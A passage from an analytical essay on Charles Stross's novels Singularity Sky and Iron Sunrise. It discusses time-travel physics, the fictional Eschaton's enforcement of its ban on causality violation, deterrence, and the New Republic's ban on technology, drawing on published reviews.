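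Their limit assumes that the computation inside the loop is of reasonable size. *Closed Timelike Curves in Relativistic Computation* (Andréka, Németi and Székely, 2011) considers a computer outside the loop that can run for ever. The computer checks every possible proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, for a contradiction. If it finds one, it sends a signal into a wormhole whose other mouth lies in the past. The signal passes through repeatedly, going further back each time, until it reaches the programmer shortly after the computer started. If no signal arrives, set theory is consistent. Only the signal is sent back, because repeated copies of the computer might pile up and collapse into a black hole.

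Stross's history requires much less than this. His computers only need to become clever enough to build something cleverer than people. A machine that could search any space of designs at once would have a large advantage, as long as it had a quick test for a good design. Writing that test may be the hard part, because there is no agreed test for intelligence. The novels' step from fast computing to a superhuman mind therefore involves a guess that intelligence is mostly a matter of search.

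### A law or a rule

Brun suggested at the end of his paper that the strange power of these computers makes closed timelike curves even less likely to exist. Stephen Hawking had already proposed in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent such curves from forming, which he called the chronology protection conjecture. According to Lobo and Crawford, as a wormhole comes close to being a time machine, the energy of the quantum fluctuations around it grows without limit and destroys it. Hawking also pointed out that "we have not been invaded by hordes of tourists from the future". Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Luminet judged in 2021 that any protecting mechanism was still unknown.

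The Russian physicist Igor Novikov instead allowed the loops to exist but restricted what can happen on them. Under his self-consistency principle, events in the future can influence the past but cannot change it. A man who travels back to murder his grandfather may well be part of the grandfather's history, but he will fail because the grandfather survived. Lobo and Crawford ask what stops him if he has plenty of opportunity and free will. Physicists have tried to avoid the question of free will by studying billiard balls that go through a wormhole and collide with their earlier selves. Luminet thinks the principle is *ad hoc*, with no real physical reason behind it.

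Neither idea fits the novels. If Hawking is right, no computer can send information into its own past, and the Eschaton cannot arise as Stross describes. If Novikov is right, the Eschaton has nothing to fear, because every attempt to prevent it has already failed. Yet Brun's program relies on Novikov's principle, as Andréka and colleagues note. The novels therefore seem to assume that the principle holds for computers but that history can still be changed.

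Deutsch's suggestion that a time traveller ends up in a different branch of the universe doesn't remove the difficulty. Brun thought his program would probably still work under it, but the Eschaton's own branch would then be safe whatever anyone did. A better answer may be that the Eschaton keeps history consistent. Novikov's principle doesn't specify what stops a time traveller from killing his grandfather, and in Stross's universe the Eschaton could do it with an asteroid. The novels' premise allows this reading, though Stross did not offer it when he explained the Eschaton to the forum.

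Unlike a law of nature, the Eschaton's rule needs an enforcer that can detect and stop violations. Reviewers differ on what the rule covers. Strange Horizons describes it as a ban on using closed timelike paths for any reason, while the example in Fourmilab concerns only attempts to prevent the Singularity. The inscription covers all violations, whatever their purpose, but only within the Eschaton's historic light cone. Since the Eschaton does not say how far in the future it lives, nobody can tell where that region ends.

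But the Eschaton's rule has an evident reason. Andréka and colleagues complain that physicists who simply assume that closed timelike curves cannot exist will never learn why, because their only explanation is the assumption itself. The settlers can at least work out why the Eschaton might object.

### Four thousand years forward and back

The New Republic's fleet is meant to detour about 4,000 years into the future, then reach Rochard's World soon after the Festival does but before the fleet has left the capital. Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* explains that the admirals hope to attack before the Festival is ready.

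If Stross's drive works like the transmitters in the first example, arriving early should take much less effort. A jump that is instantaneous in the traveller's own frame goes back in time by a number of years equal to the distance in light-years multiplied by the traveller's speed away from the destination, as a fraction of c. The ship's reply covered eight light-years, so it went back 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years. Rochard's World is forty light-years from the capital. A fleet moving away from it at a four-hundredth of the speed of light, about 750 kilometres a second, could jump there and arrive a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, before it set out.

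Such an arrival would lie well outside the past light cone of the departure, because a radio message from Rochard's World would take forty years to reach the capital. Markus may have this in mind when he writes that the fleet's plan violates causality locally but not globally. This would also explain the admirals' confidence. According to *Fasten your seatbelts, it's a wild ride*, a review on the novelist Juliet E. McKenna's website, the New Republicans think they have found a loophole.

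The loophole fails once anything faster than radio is available, and the admirals hear about the Festival in far less than forty years. Suppose news takes ten days to reach the capital, and the fleet leaves fifty days after the Festival's arrival but reaches Rochard's World on day 15. News of the battle gets home on day 25, which is 25 days before the fleet leaves, so the admirals can read the result and cancel the voyage that produced it.

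The detour through the future shows the violation more clearly. Travelling forward breaks no rule, and any fast ship does it to some extent, like the crew who reach Earth's year 10 after only six years of their own. But if the fleet turns back anywhere within 4,000 light-years of Rochard's World, its arrival there lies inside the past light cone of the turning point, so every observer will agree that it has gone back in time. The return takes at least two faster-than-light jumps, like the question and the reply, because a single jump always lands outside the light cones of the place and moment where it began. The fleet could then wait at Rochard's World for most of the 4,000 years, fly slower than light to the turning point and meet itself there. Its path would be a closed loop, though not strictly a closed timelike curve, because the jumps back are faster than light.

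Arriving after the Festival preserves the invasion that makes the admirals send the fleet. If they arrived earlier and drove the Festival away, there would be no invasion to report and no reason to sail, which is a grandfather paradox. But a quick victory after the Festival's arrival could have the same effect if the news got home before the fleet left. Martin's sixteen-microsecond error makes the fleet late enough to lose the advantage of surprise, and the admirals never find out whether a quick victory would have changed history.

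## How does the Eschaton enforce its one rule?

The Eschaton's responses to people who threaten its past range from making a fleet arrive slightly late, which is about the mildest, to blowing up their sun. It also relies on the warnings on its monuments, a few agents it recruits under the name Herman, and other societies, which fear it enough to send out their own inspectors.

### Exploding stars and falling rocks

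The inscription doesn't explain "Or else", but the ruins that explorers have found give some idea of what it means. According to Fourmilab, the Eschaton has attacked single planets with "relativistic impactors", objects moving at close to the speed of light. Where the inhabitants' mischief risked spreading, it has set off artificial supernovae to sterilise an entire interstellar neighbourhood. The reviewer thinks it feels no more remorse than people feel about the yeast they kill when they bake bread.

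An impactor needs no explosives. At 80% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much energy as about fourteen million tonnes of TNT, so an object of several thousand tonnes would hit about as hard as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The target would also have little warning, because the impactor travels almost as fast as the light from its launch. If the Eschaton launched one from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, the target could see the launch about five weeks before impact at the earliest.

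Radiation from a supernova travels at the speed of light, so people on a planet twenty light-years from the star have up to twenty years to leave, provided a starship brings them the news. Rachel fears this kind of disaster in *Singularity Sky*.

The Eschaton can blow up a colony's star without endangering its own origins, because no light from the colony can reach Earth before the scattering. While everybody still lived on Earth, it could not safely attack the people who might one day interfere with it, because they were on the planet that was about to produce it.

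The scattering spread people out, so the Eschaton could punish one society and leave most of the others alone. The Blogcritics review of *Iron Sunrise* describes it as a precaution, meant to make causality violations less likely. The result hardly supports this, because the Eschaton turned one civilisation that might have built a time machine into a great many, put them all in Earth's past and gave them the means to build starships.

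The Eschaton ordinarily enforces its rule through monuments inscribed with its threat. A threat deters only people who have heard it, and the colonies were out of touch with Earth for a long time, so each needed its own copy. Anyone who doubts the inscription can visit a planet whose inhabitants were punished for ignoring it.

### Herman's agents

Herman recruits people long before he needs them. Martin, for example, has been in his pay for ten years. The *Singularity Sky* page on Worlds Without End, a science fiction website, calls Martin a mole whom a "mysterious employer" has planted in the New Republic's navy. Martin is useful because his work gives him access to the code that controls the drive.

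Wednesday, in the second novel, has no such skills to sell. Herman gives her information and training as she grows up, but she comes to doubt that he has her interests at heart, according to the Kara.Reviews review of *Iron Sunrise*. She has good reason to doubt him. Fourmilab connects her last errand on the station with the later murder of her family, whom Herman did not protect.

Working through people like these also hides the Eschaton's involvement. If the New Republic catches Martin, its officers will see a foreign engineer and naturally suspect Earth.

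### The inspectors from Earth

The United Nations also enforces the rule, though the Eschaton has not asked it to. *Singularity Sky by Charles Stross*, a short review on the blog What Mark Read, attributes this to "enlightened self-interest", because the UN fears being caught in the punishment of somebody else. Sauve, in *Singularity Sky, Charles Stross*, says that Earth has placed agents to enforce compliance "before the Eschaton does".

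Rachel's right to inspect the New Republic's ships comes from a commercial contract. The New Republic buys its faster-than-light technology from Earth and, as Fourmilab explains, the terms of sale let Earth check that the buyer does not use it in a way that might provoke the Eschaton against either of them. Governments that export nuclear reactors attach similar conditions for similar reasons. Earth has the additional worry that the Eschaton might not distinguish between the people who misused a drive and the people who sold it.

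Rachel's job is harder than a nuclear inspector's in one respect. A nuclear inspector can look for fuel missing from a reactor, but almost any faster-than-light ship can violate causality on a suitable route. Because the equipment is legal and only such a flight plan is an offence, Rachel has to find out what the admirals intend.

Rachel has little support from the UN. In a passage that Kara.Reviews quotes, Martin tells people from the New Republic that the UN "doesn't have a foreign policy" and that various parties use it as a front when they want to look credible. He adds that getting its Security Council to agree is like herding cats. *Iron Sunrise* begins and ends with Rachel having to justify her expenses from the first novel to a UN accountant.

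### How the fleet came to be late

At the start of *Singularity Sky*, Rachel is working under deep cover in New Prague, the New Republic's capital. She can see that the navy has misunderstood the Festival and will probably lose, but she is more worried about the route its ships may take. According to the publisher's description on Books from Scotland, she and Martin have the same orders, to defuse the crisis or sabotage the fleet. In the novel, however, she has recruited him only to keep watch and doesn't know about his orders from Herman.

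When the fleet sails, Rachel, the inspector, drops her cover and joins the flagship, the *Lord Vanek*, as a diplomatic observer. Martin goes too, because he hasn't finished altering the code. The officers stage a sham trial of Martin to get at Rachel, so her presence happens to draw attention away from his sabotage.

His alteration is tiny. Light travels less than five kilometres in sixteen microseconds, and a single delay of that length would make no difference to a battle, so the error presumably grows along the way. Stross's drive is imaginary, but if a clock in it slipped by sixteen microseconds every second, for example, it would be out by little more than a second after a day's trial, which an engineer might not notice. After 4,000 years it would be out by about 23 days.

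The fleet arrives late, destroys one of the Festival's two automated warships, called Bouncers, and loses the battle. The senior officers escape and later restore imperial government in part of the colony. As far as they know, their clever manoeuvre failed.

Herman wanted the New Republic to think its plan was unworkable. If Martin had told Rachel what he found and the UN had confronted the New Republic, it would probably have denied the plan, dismissed Martin and gone ahead. It had ignored Earth's diplomats for forty years about censorship, and its admirals believed they had found a loophole in the Eschaton's rule.

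Exposing the sabotage afterwards would have been worse. Officers who discover that somebody tampered with the drive also learn that the manoeuvre might otherwise have succeeded. They can correct the code, choose their next engineer more carefully and try again, and any other navy that hears the story learns the same thing. If the manoeuvre simply fails, they will naturally conclude that it is physically impossible. Stross's universe has no law of nature against changing the past, but Martin's sixteen microseconds of bad code make it look as if there is one.

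Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens attackers with harm that outweighs any gain, from deterrence by denial, which persuades them that an attack won't succeed. The monuments and the exploding stars are deterrence by punishment. Martin's work is an unusual form of denial because it succeeds only if nobody knows about it, whereas governments that practise denial usually make their defences known.

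A quiet failure also spares the Eschaton an awkward decision, because it leaves nothing to punish. Had the fleet gone back in time and won its battle, the Eschaton could have let the matter pass, and other governments would have concluded that the threat was empty. Or it could have destroyed the New Republic, which would have killed many people who had no part in the plan and shown everyone else that time travel works well enough for the Eschaton to respond with a supernova.

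The drawback is that the admirals have learned nothing about the Eschaton. They broke its rule as far as they could, and no star exploded. They might also blame the defeat on the Festival's weapons rather than their timing, and try the manoeuvre again on a weaker enemy.

### Is it a good threat?

A threat deters best when people know exactly what it forbids. Readers of the novel disagree about whether the fleet's plan breaks the Eschaton's rule, even though the inscription seems plain. Glenn (2020) writes in *Diamond Age 75 (72)* that the attack "will certainly trigger" the New Republic's devastation. Markus thinks the plan violates causality only locally, while the Eschaton objects to global violations. The admirals have staked their state on the answer with no better information than these reviewers have.

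It is also unclear how far a society may go before it breaks the rule. Some of the civilisations the Eschaton destroyed were still trying to develop a way to violate causality, so it evidently does not always wait for them to succeed. But it permits faster-than-light ships, which could also be used to violate causality. This vagueness leads a cautious society such as Earth to avoid anything close to a violation and employ inspectors to keep others from getting close, and encourages a reckless society to look for loopholes.

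The rule's narrowness helps the Eschaton enforce it, because societies give up almost nothing by obeying. Ordinary voyages between stars don't break it, and the Festival goes unpunished for handing out immortality and machines somewhat cleverer than people on Rochard's World. Fourmilab describes the ban a little more broadly, as covering technologies that might threaten the Eschaton's existence, such as time travel. If that is right, a society could in principle offend in a way the inscription doesn't mention, but nobody seems to do so in either novel.

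The Eschaton's threat is large enough to restrain a government that mostly disbelieves it. Suppose the New Republic values recovering Rochard's World at a tenth of everything it has, and its plan is sure to work unless the Eschaton responds, in which case the state loses everything. If the chance of a response is *p*, the plan is worth trying only when (1 − *p*) × 0.1 is greater than *p*, or when *p* is below about 9%.

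If the rulers think the Festival will destroy them anyway, rescue is worth as much to them as everything they have. The 0.1 then becomes 1, and the plan is worth trying whenever *p* is below 50%. Martin and Rachel tell the young secret policeman, whom they have rescued, that the Festival did threaten the New Republic's existence, whether it meant to or not. The Eschaton's threat is therefore least effective against a regime already facing ruin, which is also the most likely to be desperate enough to try time travel.

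The Eschaton's threat has one advantage over those of human governments. When a state promises to destroy anyone who attacks it, an enemy may reasonably doubt that it will, since retaliating after the attack no longer protects anybody. A society that is trying to alter the past, by contrast, remains dangerous until somebody stops it, so the Eschaton's punishment removes the danger as well as avenging the offence. Kara.Reviews' piece on *Iron Sunrise* describes the policing as rigorous, but in that novel somebody destroys Moscow with a weapon that itself violates the rule.

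The same site's review of the first novel calls the Eschaton "capricious and unknowable" and its retaliation excessive. Caprice would be a serious fault, because people have little reason to obey an enforcer who may strike them anyway. The Eschaton has wiped out some civilisations, yet it only denied the New Republic the benefit of a manoeuvre. That record looks erratic, but explorers can find only the violent cases. An attempt that failed because of an engine fault leaves no visible damage, and the people who made it would not know that anyone had stopped them. Nobody in the novels can rule out that the Eschaton uses people like Martin first and destroys stars only when they fail.

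"Unknowable" also seems too strong. The reviewer accepts that the Eschaton is protecting its own existence, and finds it less alien than the Festival because it sometimes talks to people in terms they can understand. The charge of excess is harder to answer. An impactor aimed at a planet kills everyone on it, including people who never heard of the time-travel plan, and a supernova reaches other planets too. In the New Republic, most people are not allowed the technology they would need to understand what their admirals are doing, let alone object to it.

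Punishing bystanders gives them a reason to prevent the crime. Medieval English law used a similar principle in frankpledge, under which a group of about ten men had to answer for one another's conduct. The UN's inspections are what one would expect from societies facing that threat. Nothing in the novels shows that the Eschaton wanted this effect, and it does not seem to rely on bystanders, since it had its own man in the admiralty before Rachel arrived. The principle also works only on bystanders who can help prevent the crime. Earth can attach conditions to its exports, but a farming colony twenty light-years from the New Republic has to depend on Earth's inspectors.

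### How hands-off is it?

Reviewers describe the Eschaton's role quite differently. In a 2005 blog post titled *Singularity Sky*, Tim Bray writes that a "God-like offstage entity" forbids time travel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the Eschaton as watching over the cosmos, and Publishers Weekly writes that it "essentially rules the universe".

Bray is right that the Eschaton rarely appears, but it still intervenes in people's affairs. It infiltrates a navy and interferes in a war without telling either side, and it sends a child it has befriended into danger. Publishers Weekly's version goes too far in the other direction, since a ruler would presumably care who governed Rochard's World, and the Eschaton gives no sign that it does. Its sabotage affected only the fleet's time travel, leaving the engines and guns intact, and the fleet might well have been defeated even if it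 had arrived on time. "Hands-off" describes the Eschaton's demands fairly well but is misleading about its methods.

Some readers find the arrangement too convenient. At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Singularity Sky Iron Sunrise by Charles Stross* (2026) treats the Eschaton as one more large idea in a novel that already had enough, and the reviewer eventually lost interest in keeping track. Kara.Reviews complains that Martin and Rachel never seem to be in real danger once the fleet reaches Rochard's World.

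The possibility of a supernova gives the voyage its tension, but Martin's sabotage removes that danger while the ships are still on their way, so the battle that follows can no longer provoke the Eschaton to retaliate. The sabotage also makes Rachel's mission less important than it looks. She saves Martin's life, but the fleet would probably have arrived late without her.

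## Why does the New Republic ban technology, and what happens when the ban fails?

Rachel's second errand on Rochard's World is to deliver a cornucopia machine to Burya Rubenstein, the exiled revolutionary, in the hope that it will weaken the New Republic's control of the colony. By the time she hands it over, the Festival has given away so many that he no longer needs it. Vassily Muller, the young secret policeman whom she and Martin rescued, then tries to kill Rubenstein, who is his father. Rachel stops him with a stun gun, but he damages the machine beyond repair, an act similar to the one that began the New Republic.

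### A place for everyone

The Eschaton settled the New Republic's planets mainly with Eastern Europeans, many of whom remembered the economic collapse that followed the fall of communism. Russia lost roughly two fifths of its output between 1990 and 1998, and its prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 alone. Most of the settlers must have inherited these memories from their parents or grandparents, because anyone old enough to lose a job in 1992 would have been at least in their mid-seventies by 2050. The settlers also had cornucopia machines, which could destroy jobs in every trade at once, as the 1990s had destroyed factory jobs, because people who can copy a pair of shoes don't need to buy from a shoemaker.

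A civil war followed. The winners destroyed the last cornucopia machine and set up a feudal state that held most people to roughly the technology of 1890s Europe, so that everyone would have a place in society. They took their manners from the same period. Strange Horizons compares the result to Victorian England and Black Gate to Tsarist Russia. Both comparisons partly fit, since the place names are Russian and the social code is Victorian.

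The winners could not safely have kept even one cornucopia machine, because the machines can copy themselves. If each machine copied itself once a week, one would become more than a million in twenty weeks, and no government could then decide who owned what. For the same reason, the ban would collapse if a single machine ever got in.

The ban never applied to everyone equally. Lucas points out in his Strange Horizons review that the rulers use advanced technology where they need it, and he compares them to autocratic governments that hold on to power by controlling everyday necessities. His explanation is compatible with the settlers' fear of ruin, because people first accepted the ban out of fear and their rulers kept it to stay in power.

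The secret police, known as the Curator's Office, distrust even the aged Admiral Kurtz, whose attendant is one of their senior officers. The ban also seems to deny war heroes like him advanced medicine. Kurtz has severe dementia after two strokes and uses a wheelchair, while treatments common on Earth keep Rachel young.

### Stross's quarrel with conservatism

Stross told Lebkowsky's forum in November 2003 that the book criticised a conservative philosophy that denies that human beings have equal worth and deserve equal treatment before the law, not the everyday conservatism that values self-reliance and leaving one's neighbours alone. He named the political philosopher Leo Strauss (1899–1973) as the philosophy's most recent proponent. In Stross's account, Straussians believe that most people are worth little and exist to be led by enlightened philosophers. Abler people with less insight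 than the philosophers train as "gentlemen", patriotic warriors who defend the hierarchy. Straussians regard an equal society as decadent because its comforts weaken the urge to strive for glory.

Strauss admired Plato, whose *Republic* describes a city with much the same ranks, and Stross thought the New Republic's name might be an ironic echo. But Stross admitted that he had not been consciously aware of the details while writing, so he seems to have attached Strauss's name to the book afterwards. The timing helps to explain why, since in 2003 journalists were linking the Iraq War to American officials who had studied under Strauss or his pupils. Two weeks after his remarks about Strauss, Stross told Lebkowsky's forum that the people in power in the United States seemed to be building an ultra-conservative one-party state. He called his own politics woolly liberalism and said he tended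 to vote for Britain's Liberal Democrats.

Scholars dispute his view of Strauss. Catherine and Michael Zuckert argued in *The Truth about Leo Strauss* (2006) that Strauss was a critical friend of liberal democracy.

Whatever Strauss believed, the description fits the New Republic only in part. The state has gentlemen officers eager for a war and a population with no say in it, but it has no philosophers. Its founding motive doesn't fit either, because the settlers wanted a guaranteed place and protection from upheaval, which is close to the comfort that Stross's Straussians despise. That motive makes the New Republic's origins more sympathetic than Stross's summary suggests, and it makes the argument about the ban harder to settle.

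### Wishes for stories

The Festival's original purpose was to repair gaps in the galaxy's flow of information. It travels by starwisp, a type of probe that the physicist Robert Forward proposed in 1985. A starwisp is a fine wire mesh so light that a beam of microwaves could push it to a fifth of the speed of light. It can carry minds stored as data but no factories, so the Festival has to build what it needs on arrival. At Rochard's World it starts by taking apart objects in the planetary system for raw material.

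The Festival can make any object out of local rock, so it has no use for goods. It trades for stories it has never heard, because it can't manufacture those. It prefers to deal with other uploaded civilisations, but makes do with the people of Rochard's World because they are there.

The New Republic forbids telephones to most of its subjects, so people on Rochard's World break the law by picking one up. The Festival offers those who answer a wish in exchange for information. It cares only whether the information is new to it, so a peasant who knows an unusual folk tale can get as much as a duke can. According to Black Gate, the Festival floods the planet with cornucopia machines in exchange for folk tales and other pieces of local culture. Rubenstein trades a political tract about what a sudden singularity would do to a repressive government, and within days he sees the effects himself.

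Lucas attributes the speed of the collapse to the rulers' reliance on controlling the supply of goods, which gave them no power once every household could make its own. They cannot keep power by force either, because the naval detachment that challenges the Festival does not survive and the rebels have better weapons than the garrison.

The governor, Duke Felix Politkovsky, then removes himself from power by wishing, under fire, to be a young boy again and have adventures with three loyal, talking animal companions. The Festival grants the wish exactly, and he comes to regret it.

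### A revolution out of date

Rubenstein has waited years for the government to fall. He is serving twenty years of internal exile for leading an earlier uprising. His party follows Marxism-Gilderism, which combines the ideas of Karl Marx with those of George Gilder, an American writer who celebrated entrepreneurs and new technology. The party wants a libertarian society but argues for it in the language of communism, with the slogan "from each according to his imagination, to each according to his need".

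The Festival fulfils the second half of the slogan without the party's help. Even the underground's members soon find that they don't need a government. Rubenstein is disappointed that his organisers are as rigid as the regime they are fighting. Stross called the revolutionaries "creatures of their Straussian society", who want to hold a revolution just as their great-grandfathers did.

In the novel a Critic, Sister Stratagems the Seventh, makes the same complaint, faulting Rubenstein for clinging to revolutionary tradition in the middle of a singularity. She looks like a giant mole rat, although her kind descend from humans, and she has come down from orbit to find out why the inhabitants take so little interest in the Critics' wisdom. She takes Rubenstein north to the city of Plotsk in a copy of the walking hut of Baba Yaga, the witch of Russian folklore. On the way they pass farms floating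 in the air inside great spheres, and wild self-replicating robots. In Plotsk, towers now reach the stratosphere, and many people have altered themselves until they are no longer quite human. Rubenstein, who by then has a computer linked to his brain, sees that the revolution has outgrown him.

In *News 2.0* (2011), Martin Hirst, an Australian professor of journalism, noted that Rubenstein is a journalist by trade. Hirst compared him to reporters facing the internet, who had also lost control of something they thought they understood.

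### Class and women

In 2012 Markus Öhman, an education student at Luleå University of Technology, wrote a thesis on class and gender in *Singularity Sky*. The New Republic has a hereditary aristocracy, and its class distinctions exasperate Martin and Rachel, but Öhman found hierarchies among its opponents as well. Revolutionaries rank one another by their grasp of the ideology and their commitment to it. Critics rank one another by knowledge, and Sister Stratagems speaks obscurely in the hope of seeming learned enough to become queen. The only male Critic who appears has a military job, and the others rudely dismiss the one comment he makes.

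The New Republic oppresses women so thoroughly that, by Öhman's count, only one of them has a brief speaking part, and she is a revolutionary. He concluded that the Festival's visit frees women and turns Rochard's World for a time into "a classless anarchistic non-society" with small zones of stability. He conceded that he inferred the effect on women, because Stross doesn't show how their lives change. Any such freedom would also be brief, since many people later return to the old order and presumably to its rules for women.

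Öhman was uneasy about what Stross does mention. The duke reports that some village women became so wise that their wisdom leaked out and brought the objects around them to life. This sounds like witchcraft, which men have long accused knowledgeable women of practicing. Sister Stratagems, one of the wisest characters, rides in a witch's hut, which Öhman thinks makes her both authoritative and frightening.

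He thought Rachel escaped this pattern. During the sham court-martial she seems about to give up her power to save the man she loves, as heroines often do. Instead she uses the implants that speed up her nerves, disables everyone in the courtroom and rescues him herself. But Rachel comes from Earth, which never had the ban, and she had her implants long before the Festival arrived, so her case is weak evidence of what a week of wishes does for women who grew up under the ban.

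### Going back

When the Festival and its passengers leave, the population divides. People who want their old lives settle in Novy Petrograd, the colony's capital, where the surviving officers of the flagship have restored imperial authority. Rubenstein and the others gather in Plotsk. Martin and Rachel run their shop there for nine months, under a sign that offers "access to tools and ideas".

In 2003 Stross said that most people drifted back to what they knew. The Festival's machines had given them temporary wealth along with "a lot of headaches and atrocities", but had not fundamentally changed their attitudes. The new things were unreliable and could kill anyone who did not understand them. He thought some tools are incompatible with some views of the world.

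The sign on the shop came from *Whole Earth Review*, an American magazine that Stross had read on and off for twenty years. Doctorow asked him whether he believed, as many of its readers did, that the right tools in the right hands would cure the world's injustices. Stross did not fully agree. He thought access to tools was a good start, because people without it can spend their lives as serfs and never learn that anything better is possible. But he thought people also need equality before the law and the freedom to hold unpopular ideas. The Festival gives tools to anyone who can offer a story in exchange, and it has no interest in laws.

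In a third novel that Stross planned but dropped, set ten years later, the upheaval has spread from Rochard's World to the whole New Republic. Its navy has gone unpaid for so long that the crews turn to piracy. They rob ships by force, which annoys the established pirates, who prefer to audit a ship's cargo quietly and use the information to profit on the commodity markets.

### Rachel's argument

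Rachel defends the Festival to Vassily in the lifeboat as they escape from the flagship with Martin. She and Martin had picked him up in his emergency suit after he tried to break in on them and escaping air swept him into space. For forty years, she tells him, Earth's diplomats tried to explain to his leaders that information wants to be free. The phrase comes from Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth* publications, who said at a hackers' conference in 1984 that information wants to be free because copying it keeps getting cheaper. Brand was talking about price, and he added that information also wants to be expensive because it is so valuable. Rachel applies the phrase to censorship. The Festival has no opinion about the New Republic, but she says it treats censorship as a malfunction and sends its messages around it, much as the internet activist John Gilmore had once described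 the internet.

She then says that people on Earth had to admit they could not stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, and that trying to stop it did more harm than letting it spread. They find it easier to live with "a low background rate" of harm than with constant surveillance and censorship of everything. Lucas describes the choice as one between a free society that runs some risk of terrorism and the totalitarian state that complete safety would require, and he thinks Stross plainly prefers the free society.

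Readers have to take her word about Earth because, as William H. Stoddard points out in his review for Black Gate, none of the novel takes place there. Martin tells a policeman that he buys his legislation and insurance from Pinkertons and answers only to people he has contracts with, but Stross never shows such an arrangement dealing with a crime. For this reason, Stoddard regards Earth's anarchism as decoration.

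Rochard's World doesn't look like an example of a low background rate. The Mimes, who travel with the Festival, turn people into zombies that try to do the same to others. They were performers until radiation from a solar flare corrupted their stored minds, and the attacks may be a garbled attempt to communicate. Another group of passengers, the Fringe, sets off solar flares to create auroras. When Rubenstein's party finds the duke, he is lying mummified on a hillside. A blast from an X-ray laser has saved him from the Mimes but exposed him to dangerous radiation, and he asks to leave with the Festival. Martin later tells Vassily that "people went a little crazy, that's all", which seems to understate what happened.

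Martin also calls the visit "a sudden overdose of change", which is a better defence of Rachel's position. Earth had decades to get used to each new danger, while Rochard's World met all of them in a few days. The New Republic's censorship could not prevent the change, but it made the change come all at once, to people who had no experience of the machines and nobody to ask. Still, the Mimes would have attacked a free population as well, though one that understood such things might have defended itself better.

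The fleet supplies clearer evidence for Rachel. Lucas finds its helplessness implausible because machines the size of microbes ought to have weaknesses. He suggests that the crews could have electrified their hulls, driven the machines off with lasers and magnetic fields, or released devourers of their own. His objection is technical, but censorship also explains why the navy was unprepared, since it punished officers for raising the subject. Captain Mirsky, who commands the flagship, believes he never became an admiral because he once tried to warn the Admiralty about enemies with self-replicating weapons.

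The ban also has victims whom nobody in the novel counts. In European Russia in the 1890s, more than a quarter of babies died before their first birthday. If the New Republic limits medicine as strictly as it limits telephones, its babies die at a similar rate even in peacetime, though every other colony could show it how to save them. A fair comparison of the ban with the Festival's visit would include these deaths.

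Rachel's argument is weakest where a single incident could be enormous. Suppose one person in a million attacks others with a cornucopia machine each year. A planet of ten million people then suffers about ten attacks a year, which it can survive if each kills a few dozen. But if any one of the attackers could release a weapon that copies itself without limit, the low rate doesn't make the planet safe. Rachel seems to accept this in practice, since she works for a disarmament committee and has spent the voyage trying to stop one use of a legal machine. Her position is more moderate than her slogan. She would censor almost nothing but watch closely for the few acts that nobody could survive.

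Stoddard instead reads the story as a cautionary fairy tale. He compares the cornucopia machine to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for and does nothing to protect them from the consequences, and is reminded of the Brothers Grimm's "The Fisherman and His Wife". In that tale, a fisherman spares an enchanted fish, which grants his wife's wishes for a cottage, then a castle, then the rank of king, emperor and pope. When she asks to be like God, she ends up back in her hovel.

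The comparison suits the duke and the majority who end up roughly where they began, but not everyone. If it did, the New Republic's founders would have been right to smash the machine. The fisherman's wife loses everything because she is greedy, whereas Stross says his settlers gave up their new powers because they did not know how to use them safely. The settlers also chose to go back, while the people in Plotsk chose to keep what they had. The fairy tale has no equivalent of Martin and Rachel's shop, where customers can get a tool and some idea of what it does.

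### Free phones for Afghanistan

In October 2010 David Betz, a senior lecturer in war studies at King's College London, suggested on an academic blog that the Festival's method be tried in Afghanistan by giving every resident a free mobile phone. He filed the idea under "Fresh from the Department of Crazy Ideas" and cited *Singularity Sky* as his model. The phones would open "a real communications space", let ideas "find their own levels", and so weaken the Taliban and strengthen the government. He thought the parallels with the novel's devastating contact between a less and a more developed culture were "pretty obvious".

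Afghans were already buying phones for themselves. According to a report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) on a meeting held that June, Afghanistan had 13 million mobile subscriptions among 29 million people, up from almost none ten years earlier. The Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call the army with information, and they destroyed some towers. This supports Betz's view that phones threatened the Taliban.

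But phones do not always threaten insurgents. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, contrast Afghanistan and India, where insurgents attacked mobile networks, with Iraq, where they threatened companies that failed to keep the networks running. They suggest that phones help insurgents organise violence but also help people on the government's side. Which effect is stronger depends on the war, so Betz could not count on the ideas taking hold where he hoped. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, when phones were far more common than they had been in 2010.

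Stross's telephones are also a poor model for real ones. The New Republic on Rochard's World falls because anyone who answers a phone can ask the Festival for a machine that makes food and weapons, not because its subjects can suddenly talk to each other. Even then, most people go back to the old order when the Festival leaves.

### One prohibition and many

The New Republic forbids its people almost everything invented since about 1900. The Eschaton's only rule is its ban on time travel, so it doesn't stop the New Republic from banning telephones or the Festival from dropping them there. The New Republic's admirals are ready to break that rule, even though doing so could get their sun blown up.

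The ban helped bring the admirals to this point by denying the navy cornucopia machines and knowledge of self-replicating weapons. With them, it could have studied the Festival, defended itself or recognised that there was no invasion to repel. Its one advantage was a faster-than-light drive bought from Earth, and the only surprising thing it could do with the drive was arrive too early. It also needed a foreign engineer to improve the drive, which put the Eschaton's agent in a position to sabotage it.

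Habit may also have played a part. The New Republic's rulers exempt themselves from their own rules whenever the state requires it, keeping warships while forbidding their subjects to own telephones. Stross doesn't explain their thinking this way, but it would be natural for them to regard the Eschaton's rule as another regulation with an exception for people of their rank, and to look for a loophole.

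The New Republic's ban on technology also requires far more policing than the Eschaton's ban on time travel. Any subject of the New Republic can break its laws at home or in conversation, so the Curator's Office has to watch everybody, including the admiral. Few people in the galaxy will ever be able to change the past, so most can ignore the Eschaton's rule.

A single violation can be enough to defeat either ban. One cornucopia machine could have undone the ban on Rochard's World even if the Festival had given away no others. The Eschaton has far fewer people to watch than the Curator's Office does, but one change at the right moment in Earth's history could prevent it from ever existing.

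## What does Iron Sunrise show that the Eschaton cannot do?

In *Singularity Sky*, the Eschaton uses one engineer and a sixteen-microsecond error to defeat a time-travel plot. In *Iron Sunrise*, somebody builds a weapon that breaks the Eschaton's rule against time travel and uses it on Moscow's sun. Blogcritics puts the dead at 200 million. About three years later, the attackers are still free and somebody is murdering Moscow's ambassadors.

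### How to make a star explode

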